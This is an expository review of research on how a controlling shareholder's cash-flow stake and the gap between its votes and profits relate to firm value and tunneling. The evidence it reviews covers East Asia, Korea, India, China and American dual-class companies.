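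By contrast, Lins's study of firms in 18 emerging markets found that managers' control mattered more where protection was weak, according to Bennedsen and Nielsen. These studies also measure somewhat different things. A controller with 80% of the votes and 60% of the profits has the same 20-point wedge as one with 25% and 5%, but a much stronger reason to leave money in the firm. The evidence does not settle whether good law can make up for a missing stake.

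### Later tests

*Family Business Groups around the World* (Masulis, Pham and Zein, 2011) reports the results that fit the argument least well. It uses ownership data on 28,635 firms in 45 countries, 3,007 of them in family-controlled groups. Within pyramids, firms at the bottom had a higher q than firms at the top, even though the family's stake in them was smaller.

Masulis and colleagues also compared the family's ultimate cash-flow stake with the direct stake held by the company immediately above the firm. In the earlier example, where a family owns 11% of firm A and firm A owns 21% of firm B, the family's ultimate stake in B is about 2% and the direct stake is 21%. If the family decides how much to divert, its own 2% should matter. But the researchers found that value rose with the direct stake and not with the family's ultimate stake.

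They argue that pyramids help to finance firms that would struggle to raise money alone. The parent company invests its own past profits in a new firm, which needs less money from wary outside investors as a result. The parent's minority shareholders bear part of the cost. Firms at the bottom of the pyramid were also younger and invested more, so their higher q may partly reflect better growth prospects. The finding suggests that within a pyramid other influences on value can outweigh the family's stake, but it does not show that small stakes are harmless. Group firms that used dual-class shares or cross-holdings, which bring in little or no new money, were worth less than other group firms.

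Larraín and Tapia (2012), in *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value*, note that researchers have struggled to find a robust relationship between concentrated ownership and value. They offer an explanation for the conflicting results on the wedge. In their model, wealthy people sometimes gain control of firms that others would run better. The poor choice of controller makes those firms worth less and also tends to produce a wide wedge, so a wide wedge can accompany low value without causing it.

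*Shareholding control, ownership concentration, and the value of the Brazilian firm*, which covers 167 firms between 2010 and 2022, finds that larger cash-flow rights were associated with higher firm value only where there was one dominant controller. They were associated with lower value where several shareholders shared control or ownership was dispersed. Similarly, La Porta and colleagues found a larger effect in firms with a single large shareholder.

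Aminadav and Papaioannou's larger sample of 42,700 firms does not allow a better test of this incentive, because their main database records votes and not cash-flow rights. They confirmed that firms are more likely to have a controller where shareholders have weak legal rights against insiders, but they did not test how the controller's stake affects value.

MSCI's *How Ownership Can Shape Outcomes* (2025) has the same limitation. It compares shareholder returns at 1,906 large listed companies from 2015 to 2025, adjusting for size, industry and market development. Widely held companies outperformed controlled companies, those with a shareholder holding at least 30% of the votes, by 14.9% over the ten years. Companies whose largest shareholder held between 10% and 30% outperformed controlled companies by 11.6%. The controlled group mixes owners with large and small stakes, so the comparison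 provides little evidence about the incentive effect. Unlike q, returns also may not reflect diversion that investors correctly anticipated in 2015, because they would already have paid less for the shares.

*The value of shareholder rights in family firms* uses deaths in controlling families around the world. Families seldom choose the timing of these deaths, so this avoids some problems of comparing firms whose owners chose their stakes. Investors reacted more favorably to news that a family's control might be diluted in countries and periods with weaker shareholder rights. Dilution may also reduce the family's stake, which in theory should worry investors most where the law is weak. Their reaction suggests that they cared more about the possible reduction in the family's power.

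## East Asian firms before and during the 1997 crisis

East Asian families often ran listed firms through pyramids and cross-holdings, which made the effect of a controller's cash-flow stake easier to separate from the effect of its votes than in the rich-country sample. Claessens and colleagues studied 1,301 firms in Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, using shareholdings and share prices from 1996, the year before the crisis. Some controllers had no wedge between their votes and their cash-flow stake. Among the rest, the median wedge was 15 percentage points.

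In Claessens and colleagues' sample, 96% of firms had a controller with at least 10% of the votes, and in about 70% the largest shareholder was a family. The managers usually came from the controlling family. This simplifies the test, because managers and controllers then have much the same interests, and the main remaining conflict is with outside shareholders. The sample excludes Japan, where most firms have dispersed owners, as well as financial firms and regulated utilities.

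The data covered only listed companies, and just 41 of the 149 companies in the three largest Korean groups were listed. Samsung Life Insurance, for example, was unlisted but owned part of Samsung Corporation, so the data understate the controlling family's power over Samsung Corporation.

### The stake and the wedge together

Claessens and colleagues measured a firm's value by its market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of its common shares plus the book value of its debt and preferred shares, divided by the book value of its assets. This ratio is a version of Tobin's q, and it averaged about 1.4.

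A stake one standard deviation larger (about 12 percentage points) was associated with a ratio 0.091 higher, or 6.4% of the average. A wedge one standard deviation wider (about 7 points) was associated with a ratio 0.076 lower, or 5.3% of the average. Both estimates are more than three times their standard errors, so chance is a much less likely explanation than in the rich-country study, where the civil-law estimate was only twice its standard error.

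Because the regression includes both the stake and the wedge, its coefficient on the stake applies to a controller whose votes rise with the stake, leaving the wedge unchanged. Cases where the wedge also changes require combining the two coefficients.

| Change in the controller's position | Change in market-to-book ratio |
|---|---|
| Stake and votes both rise by 10 points | +0.073 |
| Votes rise by 10 points, stake stays the same | −0.103 |
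| Stake rises by 10 points, votes stay the same | +0.176 |

The first row is the closest to the rich-country test, where votes and stakes mostly moved together. Its estimate of 0.073 is nearly three times the 0.026 that La Porta and colleagues found in civil-law countries. The difference between 0.073 and 0.176 fits their suspicion that controllers' extra power was hiding part of the benefit of a larger stake.

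The estimates adjust for each firm's sales growth, investment, age, size and industry, and for factors common to firms in the same economy. Firms in the same business group may also not be independent observations, because they lend to and trade with one another. The results were similar when Claessens and colleagues treated each group as a single observation, which reduced the sample to 872.

Together, these variables explain only about 7% of the variation in firms' values. A controller's stake and wedge are therefore poor predictors of any one firm's value, even if the average effects are real.

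### The shape of the relationship

Average firm values generally increased with the controller's stake, peaked at stakes of 51% to 55%, and then fell. However, firms whose controllers held 41% to 50% had lower average values than those whose controllers held 36% to 40%. These averages do not adjust for other factors, and controllers with very large stakes also have great power, so the decline above 55% does not show that the incentive stopped working.

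Average value also varied unevenly with the wedge. It was highest for firms without a wedge, but firms with a wedge of 11 to 15 points did better than those with 1 to 10. Beyond 15 points, value fell steadily. In a separate regression, firms with a wedge below the median of 15 points had a ratio only 0.02 lower than firms without a wedge, a difference that could easily be chance. For firms above the median, the ratio was lower by a further 0.126.

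Claessens and colleagues contrast this with earlier American research by Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, who found harm from managers' power once managers held just over 5% of the shares. Claessens and colleagues suggest that a small holding is enough to block a takeover in the United States, whereas hostile bids were rare in East Asia and moving money to other companies takes a larger block of votes.

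The widest wedges in the charts are between 36 and 40 points. A wedge cannot be larger than the controller's share of the votes, and in 77% of the firms no shareholder had 40% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg's wedge at Meta, about 47 points, is wider than any in the charts, and a controller with all the votes and no stake would have a wedge of 100. Extending the straight-line estimates to 100 points would imply a difference of 1.76 in market-to-book ratio between that controller's firm and a sole owner's, which is more than the average firm's ratio. The line presumably bends somewhere, but these firms provide no evidence of where or in which direction.

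### Differences between economies and owners

Larger stakes went with higher value in six of the eight economies, and the relationship was statistically significant in all of those except the Philippines, which had the smallest sample. The estimates were larger than average in Indonesia and Korea, where corporate governance was weaker, as the models of diversion predict. Taiwan and Singapore showed the opposite relationship, but in Taiwan it could have been due to chance, and in Singapore it disappeared when Claessens and colleagues excluded state-controlled firms.

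Wider wedges went with lower value in all eight economies. The relationship was significant in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

The results for different kinds of owner are harder to reconcile with the incentive argument. State officials and the hired managers of a widely held parent company do not keep the dividends, so the argument implies that the stake should matter much more in family firms. Claessens and colleagues found that the stake had a similar estimated effect whether the largest shareholder was a family (908 firms), a state (111), or a widely held company or financial institution (282), though the estimate for states was not significant in one of the two regressions.

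This has at least two possible explanations. An organization with a larger stake may watch the firm's managers more closely, even if nobody in the organization profits personally. Or owners of all kinds may keep larger stakes in better firms, in which case the larger stake does not cause the higher value.

The wedge between control and cash-flow rights mattered more in family firms. The associated discount in firm value was significant at the 5% level for families, at the 10% level for states, and not at all for widely held owners. Claessens and colleagues suggest that widely held owners differ because their hired managers have fewer ways to divert money to themselves. These results are weaker than those for the whole sample because each group is smaller. Most of the estimates for wide wedges were no longer significant.

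They also tried to find out whether pyramids, cross-holdings or dual-class shares were responsible for the loss of value. Firms that used any of these had lower values, but none of the three differences was significant on its own. Only 43 firms had dual-class shares, and 37 of those were Korean.

### Falling returns as a test

The East Asian crisis began in July 1997 and left firms with far fewer profitable investments, which should have made controllers more tempted to divert company resources to themselves. If investors feared diversion most in firms whose controller had many votes but a small cash-flow stake, the shares of those firms should have fallen the most.

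Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, examined 800 firms in eight East Asian countries. During the crisis, firms whose managers had high control rights but a smaller share of the profits had shareholder returns 10 to 20 percentage points lower than other firms.

In a working paper with the same title, Lemmon and Lins (2001) reported that during the crisis Tobin's q fell 12% more in the firms where outside shareholders were most exposed to expropriation. Before the crisis, performance had changed similarly in firms with and without a wedge between control and cash-flow rights. The results held after adjusting for country, industry, risk and the strength of legal institutions.

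The crisis results add to the 1996 evidence. If firms with wide wedges had simply been worse businesses, their share prices should already have been lower before the crisis, and a steady difference in quality would not make them fall further. But a weak firm may look much like its competitors while the economy is growing and then fail in a recession, so differences in quality could still explain part of the result.

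The theory behind the test is also less clear than it first appears, because the model by Friedman and colleagues, leaving debt aside, does not predict that firms whose controllers have small stakes would suffer most. If R, the return on money left in the firm, falls from 1.2 to 0.8, a controller with a 50% stake steals 50% more. A controller with a 10% stake goes only from 88% to 92% of what they would steal with no stake. Controllers with small stakes were already taking nearly as much as they ever would, and investors should have priced that in.

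The prediction does follow if the firm, and not the controller, pays for the waste. The controller then stops where

marginal cost of diversion = (1 − αR)/(αR).

The same fall in R raises the right-hand side from about 0.7 to 1.5 for a controller with a 50% stake, and from 7.3 to 11.5 for one with a 10% stake. The crisis returns therefore fit this version better. They also fit a simpler explanation, that investors had underestimated the danger until the crisis made them pay attention to it.

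Evidence from Korea is mixed. Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, found that share prices fell less during the crisis in firms where unaffiliated foreign investors held more of the shares. Firms whose controllers had more votes than cash-flow rights had lower returns, which agrees with Lemmon and Lins. But among firms in the chaebols, Korea's family-controlled business groups, those with more concentrated family ownership lost more value. If a large family stake protected outside shareholders, it should have helped most in a crisis. The family's greater power to expropriate may have outweighed its incentive not to, or its larger stake may have become a weaker deterrent as returns collapsed, as in the model by Friedman and colleagues.

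### Whether weak firms come first

Low firm value could also cause a small cash-flow stake. Claessens and colleagues considered that a controller who thinks a firm's shares are overpriced might sell some of them while keeping the votes, and the price might later fall. They thought this unlikely to explain their results because ownership in the region changes slowly. But slow change does not rule out that families put weak firms at the bottom of their pyramids from the start.

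*The structure and formation of business groups* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2010) tested this on Korean chaebols. It starts with how a family chooses to pay for a new firm. Suppose a family owns 40% of firm A, which has $100 million in cash, and wants to buy firm B for $60 million. If A pays out its cash as dividends, the family receives only $40 million and has to find another $20 million. If A buys B, A has enough cash, but the family must share B's profits with A's other shareholders.

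A profitable firm can raise outside money easily, so the family can buy it directly and keep more of the gain. An unprofitable firm has trouble raising money, so the family uses A's cash instead. The family therefore has a large stake in the profitable firm and a small one in the unprofitable firm, even if it never diverts anything from either.

The Korean data suit this question unusually well because regulators required the large chaebols to report their full shareholdings, including those in unlisted companies, which Claessens and colleagues could not see. The sample covers 1,085 firms in 47 groups between 1998 and 2004. In the median firm, the family was entitled to 13% of the profits. The family and its affiliated companies together held 68% of the votes, but a measure similar to the weakest link put the family's control at 30%. The narrow wedges in the 1996 study therefore partly reflect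 how it measured control.

Almeida and colleagues confirmed the familiar pattern that firms in which the family had a larger stake were more profitable. They then looked at the 163 new chaebol firms for which they had profits from the year before joining, before the family's choice of ownership structure could have affected those profits. Less profitable firms ended up further down the pyramid. A firm whose profits were lower by 12% of its assets entered about 0.18 steps further from the family, where a directly owned firm is one step away and a firm below it is two. Removing the 16 firms that had come from another chaebol made no difference. Firms already in a group were also more likely to move down after a bad year.

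If families were tunneling out of firms low in the pyramid, those firms' profits should have dropped after they joined, but Almeida and colleagues found no drop between the year before a firm joined and the year after. Firms further down also did not pay lower dividends or show larger gaps between reported earnings and cash flow, which might have indicated manipulated accounts. In the published version, Almeida and colleagues (2011) attribute the poor performance of firms in pyramids to selection rather than tunneling.

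This is good evidence that weak firms often came first, at least in Korea, but it is less convincing as evidence that tunneling was absent. One year is a short time in which to detect tunneling, the sample of new firms is small, and cheap share issues to the family would not show up in profits. The period also began after the crisis, when Korea was tightening its rules. A 1999 reform made the boards of large firms more independent relative to those of smaller ones, and Black, Jang and colleagues (2015) found evidence that reduced tunneling was an important way better governance raised firms' value. Because the law defined which firms were large, that comparison depends less on where families had chosen to place their firms. However, it tests the effect of boards, not of stakes.

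Selection can hurt outside shareholders too. Almeida and colleagues found that families tended to place firms in pyramids when the purchase price was high relative to the firm's book value. The existing group company that made the purchase paid most of the price, and investors seem to have expected this. Companies through which families held other firms had a lower Tobin's q than the rest of the group, and the discount was larger for those that had made more acquisitions. The discount was roughly 5% for a company whose holdings added an average of ten percentage points to the family's control of the other firms. As in the model of a controller choosing between projects, outside shareholders can lose even if the controller diverts no money.

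The selection account weakens the finding about stakes more than the finding about wedges. Korea was one of the economies where the stake had a larger than average estimated effect in 1996, and much of that effect could reflect families keeping bigger stakes in better firms. But Korea was not among the four economies where the wedge had a significant effect, so the Korean tests do little to weaken those results. Even in the Korean data, a wider wedge went with a lower q on one of the two measures of control, after adjusting for current profits. The discount for control that exceeds the controller's stake therefore looks better supported, although share prices alone cannot show how much of it comes from money that controllers actually took.

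## Money traced between firms in India and China

Direct evidence of diversion would show money leaving one firm and, ideally, arriving at another. Business groups make such evidence possible because one family often owns very different fractions of several firms that all publish accounts. If the controller's stake affects diversion, money should move from firms in which the family owns little to firms in which it owns a lot.

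Suppose a family controls two firms, owning 10% of the first and 60% of the second. Moving 100 rupees from the first firm to the second costs the family 10 rupees and brings it 60. The first firm's outside shareholders lose 90 rupees, and the second firm's outside shareholders gain 40. The family would profit even if 80 of the 100 rupees were lost on the way, because its share of the remaining 20 would be 12 rupees, more than the 10 it gave up. Moving money in the opposite direction would cost the family 60 rupees and bring it at most 10.

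### Following a good year through an Indian group

In the 1990s the Indian company Kalyani Steels put over two-thirds of its net worth into sister companies, and earned less than 1% a year on those investments. That looks suspicious, but the investments may just have been bad ones. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002), in *Ferreting Out Tunneling*, looked for a pattern that bad luck or bad management would not produce. Their method compares the profit a firm reports with the profit it should have made, given how its industry did that year:

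1. For each firm and year, calculate the average return on assets of all the other firms in the industry, giving larger firms more weight.
2. Multiply this return by the firm's own assets to get its predicted profit.
3. Measure how much the firm's reported profit changes when its predicted profit changes.
4. Measure whether its reported profit also changes with the predicted profits of other firms in its group.

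For example, if a firm has assets of 1,000 million rupees and the return in its industry rises from 10% to 12%, its predicted profit rises by 20 million. If its reported profit rises by only 15 million, 5 million is missing, and the fourth step is to look for it in the rest of the group.

If controllers tunnel, group firms should keep less of an industry windfall than independent firms do, and the group firms in which the controller has a small stake should keep the least. The missing money should go to other firms in the group, mainly from firms where the controller's stake is small to firms where it is large. The same pattern should hold in reverse in a bad year, because a firm that earns less has less for the controller to take.

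The data cover 1989 to 1999 and contain about 18,600 annual observations, 7,521 of them from group firms. Bertrand and colleagues left out state-owned and foreign-owned firms. The average group firm belonged to a group of fifteen firms.

Their measure of the controller's stake is rough. Indian firms did not have to disclose which other companies owned their shares, so nobody could calculate a family's holdings through pyramids. The researchers instead used the percentage of shares that directors held, since families usually filled their boards with relatives and friends. On average, directors held 7.5% of a group firm, and the gap between a group's highest and lowest figures was 15 percentage points. As a check, the researchers used the percentage that small shareholders held, which should be lower where the family owns more. Random errors in these measures would tend to hide tunneling rather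 than falsely suggest it.

### What the estimates showed

An extra rupee of predicted profit raised the reported profit of an independent firm by about 1.05 rupees, and that of a group firm by about 0.75. A group firm whose directors owned no shares kept about 0.71 of each extra rupee, and every percentage point of directors' equity added 0.025 rupees. A group firm whose directors held 15% therefore kept about 1.09 rupees, roughly as much as an independent firm.

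Some of the missing money appeared as profit in other firms in the group. When the rest of the group had a windfall of one rupee, the average firm's profit rose by 0.011 rupees. Across a group of fifteen firms, this adds up to about 61% of the missing money. The other 39% may have been wasted, or it may have gone to private companies outside the data, such as the family's holding company.

Firms gained 0.016 rupees from each rupee of windfall earned by group members with directors' stakes below the group median, and nothing measurable from those above it. The evidence on which firms received the money is weaker. The firm with the highest directors' stake in each group gained 0.020 rupees from a one-rupee windfall elsewhere in the group, and the other firms gained 0.012, but this difference could easily be chance. When Bertrand and colleagues compared the top third of firms by directors' stake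 with the rest, the top third gained slightly less.

Directors' stakes also mattered in independent firms, which have no sister firms to send money to. Each percentage point added 0.004 rupees in these firms, or 0.019 after adjusting for the firm's size and age. The adjusted figure for group firms was 0.030. Part of the apparent effect on tunneling within groups may therefore have another cause, such as directors with larger stakes working harder in good years or taking less for themselves directly.

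To see how money left the firms, Bertrand and colleagues split profits into operating profit, which was sales minus raw materials, energy and wages, and nonoperating profit, which was everything else, including interest income, written-off debts and unexplained items. Operating profits rose at least as much in group firms as in independent ones. The gap came from nonoperating profit, which fell by 0.48 rupees per rupee of windfall in group firms and by 0.10 in independent ones. A firm that had a good year and then wrote off a loan to a sister company would show this pattern. Overpaying a sister company for raw materials would have reduced operating profits, so the researchers conclude that transfer pricing was not an important way of moving money out of firms in India.

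They also considered whether group firms were insuring one another. Mutual insurance should send money in both directions, depending on which firms had a good year. They found no sign that firms with larger directors' stakes had more cash to lend.

The study's results also give a reason not to rely on share prices alone. Within groups, directors' stakes had no significant relationship with Tobin's q, although they strongly predicted how much of a windfall stayed in the firm.

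### A second look at the Indian data

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, repeated the analysis with a later version of the same database and reached a very different conclusion. The original version had dropped firms that failed or stopped reporting. After the provider restored them and widened its coverage, the database had more than 47,000 observations for 1989 to 1999. Most of the new estimates cover 1989 to 2008.

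In the simplest comparison, group firms in this sample kept slightly more of a windfall than independent firms. They kept less only after an adjustment for how larger firms respond to windfalls. Adjusting for age as well gave a gap of about 0.29 rupees, close to the original estimate. But the original study treated each year's figures for a firm as independent evidence, although a firm that does unusually well one year will often do so the next. It also did not allow for profits in rupees varying far more in large firms than in small ones. Correcting both problems raised the standard error from 0.015 to 0.295, so the gap was no longer statistically significant.

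| Effect on reported profit, in rupees (standard error in parentheses) | Bertrand and colleagues | Siegel and Choudhury |
|---|---|---|
| Being in a group, per rupee of windfall, adjusted for size and age | −0.27 (0.02) | −0.295 (0.295) |
| One more percentage point of directors' equity in a group firm, per rupee of windfall | +0.025 (0.003) | −0.016 (0.007) |
| One rupee of windfall in the rest of the group | +0.011 (0.001) | +0.008 to +0.028, none significant |

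With an error that large, the new estimate is compatible with both no tunneling and twice as much as Bertrand and colleagues found. The new estimates in the last row are also too imprecise to rule out the old one.

Siegel and Choudhury also offer an innocent reason why group firms might keep less of a windfall. Group firms do more manufacturing, while independent firms more often resell finished goods. When demand rises, a manufacturer has to run its machines harder and so spends more on power, repairs and marketing. In manufacturing, a rupee of windfall raised spending on power, fuel and water by 0.16 rupees in group firms and 0.06 in independent ones. Directors' pay rose by an equally small amount in both.

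They illustrate this with two companies in the coal industry. In 2004 Gujarat NRE Coke, an independent firm, earned profits of 47% of sales, while Himadri Chemicals, a group firm, earned 4%. The original method would treat the gap as a sign of tunneling. But Gujarat made only one kind of coke, while Himadri made a range of processed products that took much more energy. Himadri spent about 7% of sales on energy, though, so energy explains only a small part of the 43-point gap.

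Energy also cannot explain the original result, because Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted it from operating profits, and group firms' operating profits still rose as much as those of independent firms. Marketing and repairs are better candidates because they fall into the remainder where the gap appeared. In the newer data, group firms' extra spending on marketing, repairs, miscellaneous items and provisions comes to about 0.14 rupees per rupee of windfall, against a gap of about 0.38. More than a third of that 0.14 is provisions, mostly for advances that may never be repaid. Siegel and Choudhury count these as a normal cost of dealing with customers, but if some of the advances went to the family's other companies, they would be a form of tunneling.

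The result for the controller's stake reversed. Group firms whose directors held more shares kept less of a windfall. Siegel and Choudhury describe the opposite pattern in their text, but this appears to be a slip, because that pattern would have agreed with the original study. They put little weight on the result. Many firms in the 1990s disclosed shareholdings only when they chose to, and the data provider has since stopped selling the figures. Only 1,717 observations of group firms were available, mostly one year per firm, and a single observation of a firm cannot show how its profits respond to anything.

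The re-examination therefore leaves the claim that Indian groups tunnel on average without reliable statistical support. It does less damage to the claim that stakes matter, because the ownership data are too poor to give a trustworthy answer in either study.

### Interest-free loans in China

In China, many of the transfers appeared in the accounts as loans, so researchers did not have to infer them from missing profits. *Tunneling through intercorporate loans* (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009) documents how controlling shareholders used such loans to take billions of yuan from hundreds of listed companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans usually carried no interest, according to VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*.

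Suppose a listed company lends its controller 100 million yuan interest-free when the market rate is 6%, giving up 6 million yuan a year. A controller with a 40% stake bears 2.4 million of that and saves 6 million in interest. If the controller never repays the loan, it gains 100 million and bears 40 million of the loss. Even a 40% stake would not deter this without a further penalty.

The loans show that money left the companies, but a test of the incentive argument also has to show that more left where controllers owned less. Guo and Ma (2009), in *Related lending*, come fairly close to such a test. They found more tunneling through loans in companies that belonged to pyramids, and less where other large shareholders could resist. A pyramid reduces the controller's stake, but it also provides more companies to lend to and makes the controller harder to identify, so the smaller stake may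 not be why tunneling was higher. Guo and Ma also found that controllers diverted less when a company had better investment opportunities, as Friedman and colleagues' model predicts.

Some of the money that controllers took was borrowed from banks. Liu and Tian (2012), in *Controlling shareholder, expropriations and firm's leverage decision*, studied privately controlled Chinese firms. Firms whose controllers had more votes than cash-flow rights carried more debt than expected for firms in their circumstances, and the controllers used the money for tunneling instead of profitable investment. Borrowing lets a controller take more than the company has earned. If the company then fails, its lenders share the loss with the outside shareholders.

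### Officials who decide but own nothing

The state controlled many of China's listed companies, often with a majority of the shares. The officials and appointed managers who ran these companies had no personal stake in them. If a personal stake were the only thing that stopped controllers from taking a company's money, state-controlled companies should have lost the most money this way.

Most of the evidence comparing state and private controllers contradicts the idea that owning a stake deters expropriation. Guo and Ma did not find that state ownership harmed companies. Two other papers examine state companies whose control changed hands. *Tunneling or Not* found that private buyers who took over state companies before 2003 tunneled so heavily that profitability and share performance deteriorated. *Corporate Ownership, Debt, and Expropriation* (2013) found that companies under private controllers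 had more debt, because those controllers used borrowing to expropriate the other shareholders. These private controllers seem to have taken more than state officials did, even though they owned part of the company and the officials owned none of it.

One likely reason is that officials have trouble getting the money for themselves. A loan to a private controller gives that controller the cash, but a loan to a state-owned parent company moves it from one public body to another, and an official who wants any of it must then embezzle it or arrange a bribe. Having no stake does less to encourage diversion when the official would keep little of the money. In the quadratic model, an official with no stake who personally receives a fifth of whatever the company loses will divert as much as an owner with an 80% stake, if both face the same personal costs.

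Officials can still use a company for purposes its outside shareholders would not choose. A manager may lend the company's money to a failing factory in the same state group to avoid laying off its workers, and the outside shareholders lose as much as if the manager had stolen it. Siegel and Choudhury included state-owned firms in some of their Indian estimates. In the models with the most adjustments, a state-owned firm's profit rose by about one rupee less per rupee of industry windfall than that of a comparable independent private firm. They call this an association with tunneling, but overstaffing or price controls could also produce it, and the gap was small or absent in some of their simpler models.

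The comparison between officials and private buyers has its own weakness, since governments chose which companies to sell, and a buyer who planned to loot a company might have outbid one who did not. The Chinese government also tightened its rules on tunneling from 2003 and enforced them more strictly, and *Tunneling or Not* finds that better legal protection had a significant effect on how companies performed after privatization.

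### Making controllers' shares tradable

At the end of 2004, about 64% of the shares of companies listed on China's domestic stock market could not be traded there. The state owned roughly three-quarters of these non-tradable shares, and most of the rest belonged to other founding shareholders. Holders of non-tradable shares could vote and collect dividends but did not gain when the share price rose. Controllers therefore had a large stake in the company's profits and almost none in its market value.

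A reform that began in 2005 converted these shares into ordinary tradable ones, and most listed companies had completed it by 2007. Holders of the converted shares had to compensate the public shareholders, usually by giving them some shares. If a controller with 60% of a company gave up three shares for every ten the public held, its stake would fall to 48%, which would usually be enough to keep control. The reform therefore made many stakes somewhat smaller but tied their value to the share price.

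A stake that the controller can sell may be a stronger deterrent, because the share price reflects what investors expect the controller to do next. Suppose a controller with 30% of the shares takes 100 million yuan from the company. If the company's market value falls by 100 million, the controller loses 30 million on its shares and still gains 70 million overall. If investors expect more diversion and the value falls by 400 million, the controller loses 120 million, which is more than it took. The deterrent works only if investors notice the diversion and the controller cares about the share price, perhaps because it plans to sell shares or borrow against them.

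Liu and Tian compared private firms before and after the reform. Afterward, excess debt fell at firms whose controllers had more votes than cash-flow rights, and investors reacted more favorably when firms announced deals with their controllers. Liu and Tian conclude that tunneling fell. Neither measure traces money directly, though, and the second again relies on investors' judgment.

*Principal–principal agency problems and stock price crash risk* measured the risk of sudden collapses in share prices, which can happen when insiders have been hiding bad news. The risk fell after the reform, and it fell more in companies that had suffered heavy tunneling beforehand and in those where the controller held a larger proportion of the shares. The last result is the most relevant to the incentive argument, because tying the controller's stake to the share price should matter more when the stake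 is large. But companies with large controlling holdings probably also had the most untradable shares, so the reform changed other things about them besides the controller's incentives.

The reform may also have changed how controllers used deals within their groups. *Internal capital market mergers in weak external market environment* found that after the reform, companies that merged with related firms improved their performance significantly more than those that merged with unrelated firms. If controllers had used these mergers mainly to take money out of the acquiring companies, those companies should have done worse.

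It is hard to credit the reform with all of this, because almost every listed company went through it within about two years, leaving no lasting group of unreformed companies for comparison. The government was also acting against tunneling in other ways. Stricter enforcement had begun only in 2003, and in 2006 eight government authorities jointly ordered companies to resolve the loans to their controllers. VoxChina credits that order with largely clearing the loans. In 2008 a tax reform ended lower rates for companies with foreign investment, and *Ownership, tax and intercorporate loans in China* (2019) examines whether that changed tunneling through such loans. The disappearance of the loans is therefore poor evidence that tradable stakes deter diversion. The results on crash risk are somewhat better evidence, because they differ between companies in a way that a general crackdown would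 not obviously explain.

*Public governance and tunneling* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that China's later anti-corruption campaign reduced tunneling further, with larger reductions in companies outside state control and in those where the controller's votes greatly exceeded its cash-flow rights. In this case, the stronger threat of punishment had the most effect where the controller's financial incentive not to tunnel was weakest. That agrees with the quadratic model but not with the West European results on wedges, perhaps because an anti-corruption campaign threatens controllers personally.

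Diversion remains a problem in China two decades after the reform. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) reports that Chinese share prices now reflect company information about as well as American prices do, but the market still does too little to deter fraud by controlling shareholders. Controllers can now lose money when the share price falls, but some can evidently still take more than they would lose.

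## American companies with two classes of shares

China's reforms came too close together for researchers to separate their effects. American companies with two classes of shares allow a cleaner comparison. They operate under much the same law, and each company's charter sets how many votes each class carries, so insiders with similar voting power can have very different cash-flow stakes.

In a company with one class of shares, every share an insider buys adds both votes and a claim on profits. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny's 1988 study of 371 large American firms found that Tobin's q rose as directors' holdings increased to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose slightly after that. Perhaps the profits motivated directors at first and the votes then protected them from removal, but the study could not separate the two effects with ordinary shares.

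Hettler and Forst, in *Disproportionate Insider Control and Firm Performance*, studied dual-class firms between 2000 and 2014. In the median firm, insiders had 62.4% of the votes and 24.3% of the cash-flow rights. If they gave a relative $1 million in unearned pay, they would bear $243,000 of the cost. With a single class of shares, they would also have had 62.4% of the cash-flow rights and would have borne $624,000.

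About 35% of American companies that went public in 2025 had shares with unequal voting rights, up from about 10% in 2000 (Adams and Ferreira, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, 2026). In June 2026 the rocket company SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Elon Musk has about 42% of its cash-flow rights and more than 80% of its votes.

### Opposite effects of profits and votes

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, built the first comprehensive list of American dual-class firms, covering 1995 to 2002. The list included about 6% of public companies, many of them family firms and media companies. On average, insiders held 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. In about two-fifths of the firms, insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the cash-flow rights.

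Tobin's q was higher where insiders had a larger cash-flow stake and lower where they had more votes. Claessens and colleagues had found much the same in East Asia, but their sample covered eight economies with very different laws.

In an earlier version of the study, *Incentives vs. Control* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2004), value rose with the stake at a declining rate, so an extra percentage point mattered most when insiders owned little. The model of a controller choosing between projects predicts such a curve, while the quadratic model of diversion predicts a straight line.

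Sales growth, capital spending, and spending on research and advertising followed the same pattern as value. Gompers and colleagues concluded that insiders with many votes invested too little, and that those with larger cash-flow stakes pursued more aggressive strategies. Bolder investment may therefore contribute as much as reduced diversion to the higher value of firms whose insiders own more.

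### Cash, pay, acquisitions and investment

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list of firms to look for decisions that cost outside shareholders money. They divided insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the profits. This ratio averaged about 2.2, and when it is higher, insiders bear less of the cost of their decisions. The table shows what changed when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, an increase of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 depending on the test.

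| Outcome | Change when the ratio is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Value to outside shareholders of an extra dollar of cash in the firm | 8 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay (average $3.5 million) | $1.05 million higher |
| Return on the firm's shares in the five days around an acquisition announcement | 1.04 percentage points lower |
| Value to outside shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 27 cents lower |

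Insiders with high ratios also paid less attention to investors' objections. For the acquisitions that investors received worst, firms with low ratios had an estimated 9.3% chance of abandoning the deal, compared with 0.6% for firms with high ratios. All four effects in the table were larger in firms whose insiders had at least half of the votes.

Only higher pay necessarily moves money to the person in charge. An extra $1 million a year is little for the firms in the pay sample, which had average assets of $7.5 billion. Losing 27 cents of value on each extra dollar of investment could cost shareholders far more. This suggests that in the United States, where courts review a controller's dealings with the firm fairly strictly, small stakes do more harm through poor business decisions than through tunneling.

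However, the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they give up cash-flow rights. Masulis and colleagues never enter the two separately, so the results could come from either one, as Adams and Ferreira point out.

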